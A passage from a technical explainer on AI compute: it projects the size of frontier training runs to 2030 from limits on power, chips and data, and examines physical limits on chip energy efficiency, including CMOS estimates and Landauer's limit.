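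Measurements roughly support the size of these numbers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200 on AA-AgentPerf, so 10,500 GB300s would serve about 600,000 agents and the same number of H200s about 15,000. At the benchmark's average context of 27,000 tokens, the formula gives 1.1 million agents on the GB300s. The two results should differ somewhat because the benchmark runs DeepSeek V4 Pro, a different model from the one used in the formula, and its agents also read prompts and wait for tools.

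At the same rate, the 1.5 million GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could run about 86 million agents. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They base this on forecast shipments of the memory that AI chips need, and note that delays in building data centres could delay the use of some chips.

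## How large training runs could become by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a developer could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4 and roughly 10,000 times that of GPT-4. The estimate covers only technical feasibility, not whether anyone will pay for such a training run.

### Four separate limits

Epoch AI calculated the largest run each resource would allow if everything else were plentiful. The ranges come from simulations that randomly sample plausible values for uncertain inputs, such as the growth of chip production.

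| Resource | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time for sequential steps | two to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

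Power is the tightest limit, followed by chips. The latency limit is too far away to matter this decade.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B. Its 16,000 H100s needed about 27 megawatts, at 1,700 watts per chip including servers and cooling. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of two and longer runs by a factor of three, for a combined factor of 24. That leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

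American data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, it could supply the run with about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the run needs.

Chips looked less scarce. Epoch AI expected that each year chip production would grow by 30% to 100% and the speed of new chips by 44%. In its median projection, one developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents for training, five times as many as a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need.

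The data estimate is the least certain. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of text, about 30 times the largest training sets known in 2024. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, 30 times the data means 30 times the parameters and 900 times the compute, which gives 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video could add as much again, but that depends on how many text tokens an image counts as. Epoch AI used a central value of 22 and a range of 2 to 290.

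Mixture-of-experts models may need far more data than this calculation assumes. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* cites research which found that a model using one in 32 of its parameters trains best on six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. Meta found about 40 tokens per parameter to be optimal for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, so Nesov suggests 240 for the sparse one. With 240 tokens per parameter instead of 20, a given stock of data supports a run only a twelfth as large, and Epoch AI's range drops to between 5 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. At the low end, data would run out before power. Developers could then train on synthetic data, which Epoch AI left out of its range. It estimated that generating enough might double the compute a model requires.

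### Chips sold and chips installed

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives a slightly lower figure for compute and a higher one for power. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 and need about 10 gigawatts.

So far, chip sales have grown fast enough. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. The 2024 forecast implied growth of between 1.9-fold (1.3 × 1.44) and 2.9-fold (2 × 1.44) a year, so actual growth is in the upper half of that range.

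The installed stock of chips includes those sold in earlier years, so it can keep growing quickly for a while after annual sales stop growing. If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, the last year's sales make up 60% of everything sold so far. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025, about 12 million would then date from that year. Another year of such growth would add 30 million and bring the total to 50 million. If sales instead stayed at 12 million, the total would still rise by 60%, to 32 million.

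If the stock of running chips grows 2.5-fold a year from 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it will reach about a billion by mid-2030. OpenAI had about 11% of the running chips in December 2025, and the same share of a billion would be 110 million. That is close to Epoch AI's median projection from 2024, but only part of the fleet would be available for a single run.

Training compute can't outgrow the world's stock of chips forever. *AI in 2030* says that a leading run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasts. In that paper, Epoch AI projects that runs will grow 4.5-fold a year and the stock 2.3-fold. At those rates, the share nearly doubles each year and reaches 37% after four years. The 2024 study assumed that one company could gather at most about 40% of the supply for a run. Once a company reached that limit, its runs could grow only as fast as the stock.

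The 2024 study projected that two manufacturing steps would limit supply. One is advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. The other is the production of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that hold a model's weights and caches. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a year later. Memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. Making the processors themselves was less of a constraint, because two million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production lines.

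This forecast held up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that packaging and memory, rather than the processors, had been the bottlenecks in 2025. That leaves some room for growth, since AI companies can outbid phone makers for TSMC's wafers once there is enough packaging and memory. Supply can also grow quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

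### The largest data centres

The record for one site has grown faster than chip sales. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found a doubling time of nine months for the leading ones. The table shows some of the record holders. The values from July 2026 onwards are projections that Epoch AI made in June.

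| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 | Google's Goodnight | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The seven-month figure is based on only ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to allow for errors in size and date, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI also expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the record size is planned to grow only 2.2-fold a year, a little more slowly than chip sales.

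Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene together have about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Companies can divide a data centre among many tasks, so they may never have used the full capacity of either site for one training job.

### A projection to 2030

Suppose that a developer uses a million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Colossus 2 has, for 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak. The run would amount to

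10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

nearly seven times the compute of Grok 4. The table starts from this run in mid-2026 and lets the number of chips grow at the rate of chip sales or at the rate of the largest site.

| Middle of | Chips, growing 2.5-fold a year | FLOP in 100 days | Chips, growing 3.3-fold a year | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 1 million | 3.4 × 10²⁷ |
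| 2027 | 2.5 million | 8.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 2028 | 6.3 million | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 11 million | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 16 million | 5.3 × 10²⁸ | 36 million | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2030 | 39 million | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 119 million | 4.1 × 10²⁹ |

Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between the slower and faster paths' results for 2030. The slower path would need about 4% of a world stock of one billion chips, roughly the share that a million chips represent today, while the faster path would need 12%. Planned sites also fit the slower path better. Hyperion should have 3.7 million chips at the start of 2028, compared with 4 million on the slower path and 6 million on the faster one.

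The projection may be too high for 16-bit training, because H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed. Vera Rubin is about nine times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic but only four times as fast in 16-bit. Rubin chips counted as a million H100-equivalents would therefore do less than half as much 16-bit arithmetic as a million H100s.

### The power it would need

In spring 2026, New Carlisle held the record with about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts its power capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and its capital cost at $35 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, the same computing speed would need about a quarter of the power after four years.

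On these figures, the slower path's 39 million H100-equivalents would need 16 gigawatts in 2030, and the faster path's 119 million would need 48. More efficient chips than New Carlisle's are available. The requirements would be about 12 and 36 gigawatts if we started from the B300's 1,100-watt limit and added the same proportional overhead for servers and cooling that Epoch AI assumed for the H100.

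The faster path looks out of reach. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, and Epoch AI forecast that power capacity for AI in the United States could grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. One run on the faster path would take most of that capacity. A run on the slower path would take between a quarter and a third, which is possible for one company but leaves little room for error. In the same forecast, a leading run could need more than 4 gigawatts.

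No single site is likely to supply even 12 gigawatts. Epoch AI's 2024 study judged that a run powered by one local grid was unlikely to exceed 10 gigawatts, so a larger run would have to use several regions. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued from New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts, the largest site would have about 35 gigawatts by mid-2030, but that is five times the capacity of the Grand Coulee dam, the largest power plant in the United States.

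The same method can test Epoch AI's original estimate that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 6 gigawatts. A 100-day run at 40% of the 16-bit peak would need 58 million H100-equivalents, which would draw 24 gigawatts if efficiency improved for four years from New Carlisle's level. Extending the run to 200 days would halve the power needed, and doubling the speed with 8-bit arithmetic would halve it again, to 6 gigawatts. The original estimate is therefore consistent with recent trends only if the run is that long and 8-bit arithmetic doubles its speed.

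The power saving from 8-bit arithmetic is doubtful. DeepSeek-V3 and Tao and colleagues' test model were trained mostly in 8 bits but reached only about 40% of peak 16-bit throughput, no more than Llama did. Unless developers make better use of 8-bit arithmetic, a 200-day run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 12 gigawatts.

More power is affordable but slow to arrive. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a gas power plant costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captures its carbon dioxide, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centres can also take two years or less. Transmission lines take longer, at about ten years, and new plants recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Transformers can take up to two years to arrive. Epoch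 AI thought that companies could get far more power if they planned three to five years ahead. For a run in mid-2030, they would have to decide by mid-2027 at the latest.

### Why developers don't train for years

A developer could also get more compute from the same chips and power by training for longer. But a longer run has to start earlier, with older and fewer chips, so a run that starts later can overtake it.

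A simple version of the argument gives the best length. Suppose that the speed of the cluster a developer can afford grows by a factor of g each year, that the run keeps the cluster it starts with, and that it has to finish on a fixed date. A run of L years then performs an amount of computation proportional to

L × g^(−L), which is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln g.

If hardware performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and nothing else changes, the best length for a training run is three years. Epoch AI found in 2024 that spending on training runs was also growing 2.5-fold a year. Together these raise g to 3.5 and cut the best length to just under ten months. Better training methods shorten it further, since a run that starts early may also miss the newest methods. If, for illustration, methods tripled what developers got from each operation every year, the best length would be five months.

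Total computation is not very sensitive to run length near the optimum. A run half as long as the optimum performs 82% as much computation, and the developer can use the chips for other work in the meantime. The model also exaggerates the disadvantage of starting early, because developers can add chips or change some of their methods during a run.

Run lengths grew by about 20% a year between 2010 and 2024. If that continued, a run like Llama's, which took 72 days, would last about seven months by 2030. The threefold saving in Epoch AI's power estimate comes from this longer run. *AI in 2030* instead expects most further growth in training compute to come from more and better chips, with runs still lasting a matter of months. Without the threefold saving, Epoch AI's original calculation would give about 17 gigawatts instead of 6.

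### Whether spending can keep growing

Nesov argues that training compute will grow much more slowly after about 2028 because AI companies will not be able to afford to keep up the current pace. The clusters of 100,000 H100s in 2024 cost $4–5 billion each, and the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for Abilene in 2026 cost $22–28 billion, an increase of about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will fund unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

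Once spending stops rising, compute can grow only as chips get cheaper, which he estimates would slow its growth from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. He estimates that training systems will become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase will take another 22 years.

This argument applies more to the 2030s than to 2030 itself. Nesov expects a $140 billion system to train models with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Two more years of growth at 1.4-fold a year would bring that to 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, the same figure as in *AI in 2030*. He estimates 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the 2026 system, and if spending stalled now, four years of cheaper chips would raise that only to 1.5 × 10²⁸.

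One reader of the essay objected that Nvidia's profit margins would probably shrink, which could cut the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut would happen only once and would save fewer than three of the 22 years. Another reader estimated growth from the supply of chips instead of money. In that estimate, chip production keeps growing 1.3-fold a year after the slowdown and chips improve 1.2-fold a year, which together give growth of 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years, so the slowdown would be milder but would still occur.

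Another objection is that AI companies take a while to learn how to use bigger clusters, so a slowdown in compute by 2029 might not visibly slow progress until 2031 or 2032. The same reader expected factory capacity to become a constraint around 2028, which could slow growth even if investors were still willing to pay.

Spending had not slowed by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures cover all uses of compute, so they don't show how much either company would spend on one training system. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

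There are also signs that the growth can't last. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, further increases would depend on borrowing, raising money from investors or faster revenue growth. Investment in computing infrastructure had already doubled as a share of American GDP, to 1.4%. *AI in 2030* projects that if AI developers' revenue keeps tripling each year, it will reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify the cost. That forecast and Nesov's differ mainly on whether customers will pay that much in time.

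### Why a ceiling is not a forecast

Developers don't have to train the largest model they can. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though its supply of chips was growing. Colossus 2 could match Grok 4's training compute in about two weeks at 40% utilization, but there is no public compute estimate for any training run larger than Grok 4's.

A smaller model can be the better choice because it costs less to serve, which matters more as the number of users grows. Reinforcement learning can improve it without a larger pre-training run, and the model can use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI reports that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. A company that spends far more on one than the other could therefore save money by balancing them, so Epoch AI expects both to keep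 growing. However, a developer can also use more inference compute to postpone a large training run for a year or two without falling behind.

Better methods have a similar effect. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability that developers get from each operation, and it improves with better model designs, training data and optimizers. Researchers often combine it with the actual operation count into "effective compute", the amount of compute an older method would have needed for the same result. If a developer's training compute grows 3.3-fold a year and new methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, its effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If the developer kept its runs the same size, effective compute would still grow threefold a year.

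Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. These prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between providers, so they are a poor guide to how much training compute new methods save.

Progress in algorithms may itself depend on compute, because researchers have to test new ideas in experiments and some improvements show up only in large models. *AI in 2030* therefore treats better algorithms mainly as ways to use more compute, though it acknowledges that abilities could improve faster than it projects if compute is not the bottleneck. One commenter replying to Nesov guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding chips and staff today, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years.

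## How far energy efficiency can still improve

Once a site uses all the electricity it can get, its chips can do more work only by spending less energy on each operation:

throughput (FLOP/s) = power (watts) ÷ energy per operation (joules).

Efficiency is usually measured in FLOP/s per watt, which is the same as FLOP per joule because a watt is one joule per second. The Llama 3.1 405B training run used 1,700 watts per H100, including servers and cooling, and achieved 400 teraFLOP/s per H100, so each operation took 4.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). At this rate, a gigawatt of power for 100 days is enough for 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the compute used to train Grok 4.

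### Energy per operation today

According to TOP500, LineShine performs 52.07 gigaFLOP/s per watt on HPL, or 19 picojoules per operation. An H100 at its rated 700 watts and 989 teraFLOP/s uses 0.71 picojoules per operation, 1/27 as much. The table includes other cases, and its HPL-MxP values assume that the machines draw the same power as on HPL.

| Hardware and work | Format | Picojoules per operation |
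|---|---|---|
| LineShine, HPL | 64-bit | 19 |
| El Capitan, HPL | 64-bit | 16 |
| KAIROS, HPL | 64-bit | 14 |
| LineShine, HPL-MxP | mixed | 5.3 |
| El Capitan, HPL-MxP | mixed | 1.8 |
| H100s training Llama, with servers and cooling | 16-bit | 4.3 |
| H100, chip only, at peak | 16-bit | 0.71 |
| B300, chip only, at peak | 16-bit | 0.49 |
| B300, chip only, at peak | 4-bit | 0.08 |

The number format explains much of the gap between LineShine and the H100. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers involves 53 × 53 pairs of mantissa bits, 44 times as many as for two BF16 numbers. The LineShine figure was also measured on a whole machine while it was running, whereas the H100 figure is one chip's peak rating.

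The equipment around a chip uses more power than the chip itself. Epoch AI estimates that the other parts of a server multiply GPU power by 1.53, network switches and other equipment by another 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4, for a total of 2.44. This overhead raises the H100's 0.71 picojoules to 1.7, and a utilization of 41% raises that to the 4.3 picojoules of the Llama run. Better servers, networking and cooling could therefore cut energy use by a factor of 2.44 at most.

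Efficiency also tends to fall slightly as systems grow (TOP500, 2026). KAIROS, a small French machine, leads the Green500, which ranks the TOP500 machines by HPL speed per watt. Germany's JUPITER Booster uses the same Nvidia chips and network and is 328 times as fast, but it does 14% less work per joule, based on the 15.79 megawatts that Tom's Hardware lists for it.

### Where the energy goes

Today's processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) circuits, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging tiny capacitances. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for energy use. A femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule.

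| Step | Femtojoules |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 |

By these figures, arithmetic takes about a fifth of the H100's 0.71 picojoules. Much of the rest goes into charging and discharging wires. A one-centimetre wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, so charging and discharging it at 0.7 volts turns about 1 picojoule into heat. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but the capacitance per centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and chips now contain kilometres of wire.

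Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times the energy of an operation on it. Even when the memory is on the chip, fetching an 8-bit weight from outside the processor core can take more than ten times the energy of a multiply-add, according to *AI-on-Chip Systems*.

Chips save energy on memory reads the same way they save memory bandwidth, by using each number many times per read. When a 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits generates text for a single user, reading its weights takes about 2.8 joules per token, and the arithmetic takes about 0.02. If 300 users share each read, each user's share is about 0.009 joules per token, which is less than the arithmetic takes.

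Transistors also leak current while switched off. Engineers in the early 2000s expected leakage to consume more energy than switching, but a new transistor shape, the FinFET, cut it by orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of their final model because they expect it to stay small as long as voltages don't fall too far.

### The rate of improvement

Computers doubled their operations per joule every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling time of three years, or 26% growth a year. Its later analysis, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), found a doubling time of two years, and Epoch AI still gave that rate in November 2026. The best 16-bit ratings in 2024 were 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for the H100 and 2.1 × 10¹² for Meta's MTIA.

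That rate may overstate recent progress. The B300 performs about 2.25 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic within its 1,100-watt limit, or 2.0 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. This is no better than the MTIA's efficiency and 1.45 times the H100's after three years, a gain of 13% a year. If each chip uses its shortest format, 8 bits on the H100 and 4 on the B300, the gain is 4.3-fold, or 63% a year. Most of that gain came from shorter numbers, which developers can't shorten much further, though two chips are weak evidence for a trend.

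### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs, so the gate loses information about what went in. The laws of thermodynamics don't allow that lost information to vanish without a trace, and the surroundings have to take it up as heat. For each erased bit, the heat is at least

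kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor ln 2. The slip is too small to affect their result.) Switching even the cheapest logic gate in the table takes 35,000 times as much.

Transistors can't get close to Landauer's limit, because heat makes electrons move at random. In a simple model, a bit held in place by an energy barrier E flips by accident with a probability of about e^(−E/kT) per clock cycle. With a barrier at Landauer's limit, kT ln 2, the probability is one half. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second. If each transistor held a bit, there would be about 600 errors a second with a barrier of 40 kT, and about one every nine days with a barrier of 60 kT, which is 87 times Landauer's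 limit.

The difficulty of lowering voltage also limits efficiency. At room temperature, even an ideal conventional transistor needs 60 millivolts more at its input to raise its current tenfold. Circuits can in theory work at 36 millivolts, but a transistor would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings. Low voltages also slow circuits down, so each transistor leaks for longer during an operation. For some circuits, energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts, while today's chips run at about 0.7 volts.

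Potapov (2026) writes in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* that Landauer's bound assumes infinitely slow operation, so a chip that has to finish its work in a set time needs more energy than the bound.

### The limit for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become if designers optimised them for energy alone. Their formula adds the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

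energy per operation = Q·N + c·L·N·V².

Here Q is the energy to switch one transistor, N the number of transistors that switch, c the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of wire per transistor and V the voltage. The model varies the number of transistors and the number of wires separately, but over the same range.

| Quantity | Today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 10⁻¹⁶ or more | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
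| Switches, and wires, per 4-bit operation | – | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per metre) | 200 | 20 to 200 |
| Wire length per transistor (nanometres) | about 240 | 12.5 to 190 |
| Voltage | about 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The lower end of the range for switches is based on a 4-bit multiplier design, which needs about 300 transistors, with about a tenth of them switching at a time. The upper end allows for control circuits and other overhead.

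At the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale), the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Ho and colleagues drew many random values from the ranges and obtained a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. This is about half the efficiency that the middle values give, because a large energy value for either the transistors or the wires makes the total large even when the other is small.

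For 16-bit numbers, which are four times as long, they divided the 4-bit figure by four squared, or 16. The result is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency could improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000. With 207 times the efficiency and the same overhead and utilization as in the Llama run, a training run using a gigawatt for 100 days would perform 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, twice as many as the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

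The estimate is probably optimistic about data movement, because it uses the wire lengths inside an arithmetic unit and has no separate term for main memory. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 295 operations for every byte its memory can deliver. If reading each bit still took 5 picojoules and the memory ran at full speed, reading alone would use 0.14 picojoules per operation, 40 times the estimated limit for the arithmetic. The chip could then become only about five times as efficient as the H100. To get near the 207-fold gain, engineers would have to make memory access use much less energy or reuse each byte far more often.

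Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, adopts the 200-fold figure for present technology, so it does not independently confirm that figure. It also estimates how much other technology could improve efficiency before reaching Landauer's limit. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about three million times its figure for today's chips. If reliable operation required 60 kT per bit, the factor would drop to about 35,000.

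### How many years that leaves

If efficiency grows by 40% a year, chips would achieve the central estimate of a 207-fold gain about 16 years after the H100's 2022 release, in about 2038. A 50-fold gain would come in about 2034 and a 1,000-fold gain in about 2043. If efficiency doubles every three years instead, the 207-fold gain would come in 2045. If 16-bit efficiency keeps growing by only 13% a year, as it did from the H100 to the B300, the remaining 140-fold gain would take 40 years. Progress would probably slow well before the limit, because the last improvements are likely to be the hardest.

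Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while powering it for five years would cost roughly $3,000. If chips became very cheap, electricity would determine the price of computing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering the chips for a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $20 billion at the H100's peak efficiency and about $100 million at the CMOS limit.

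### Hardware outside the estimate

The CMOS estimate covers digital chips that keep memory separate from logic, represent data as electric charge and lose the energy of each switching operation as heat. Other designs differ in one or more of these ways.

**Computing inside memory** multiplies each weight where it is stored, which avoids the 80 picojoules needed to fetch a 16-bit weight. Groq's chips, the fastest in the earlier comparison of writing speeds, save some of this energy by keeping weights in memory on the processor. Capacity is limited because such memory takes up much more chip area per bit than ordinary main memory, and a model with a trillion parameters has a trillion weights to store. Training is harder still because it rewrites the weights at every update.

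**Analog computing** usually builds on the same idea. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage that represents the input produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. The currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so a whole column of multiply-adds takes a single step. But noise and small differences between cells limit the precision, and converting the results back to digital form takes energy. Where thermal noise sets the limit, each extra bit of precision takes about four times as much energy.

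**Optical links** carry data as light instead of electrical signals, and their energy use depends little on distance. Data centres already use them between racks and buildings. Inside a server they would save little power. At 1 to 10 picojoules per bit, an H100 receiving 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink uses 4 to 36 watts for the transfer, at most 5% of the chip's power. Lasers and the conversion between light and electricity would offset part of the saving. The greater benefit would be more bandwidth between chips, which would raise utilization.

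**Reversible computing** is the only one of the four that could get below Landauer's limit. Its circuits keep enough information to work out their inputs from their outputs, so they don't have to erase bits, and they return most of the electrical energy used in each switching operation to the power supply. The start-up Vaire Computing says its first chip design can recover half the energy used in its resonator, the part that stores energy between switching operations. Even if a whole chip could do the same, its energy efficiency would only double. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Hannah Earley showed in 2022 that reversible computers must still give off some heat, though much less than conventional ones.

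The main obstacle is speed, because a circuit has to change its voltages gradually to recover the energy. The loss per switch is roughly inversely proportional to the time taken. A chip that ran at a tenth of the speed would therefore use about a tenth of the energy per operation, but a developer would need ten times as many chips for the same throughput. At the H100's prices, replacing one chip with ten slower ones would save $2,700 of electricity over five years and cost $270,000 in extra hardware. To get ten times the throughput from a fixed supply of power, the developer would need a hundred times as many chips.
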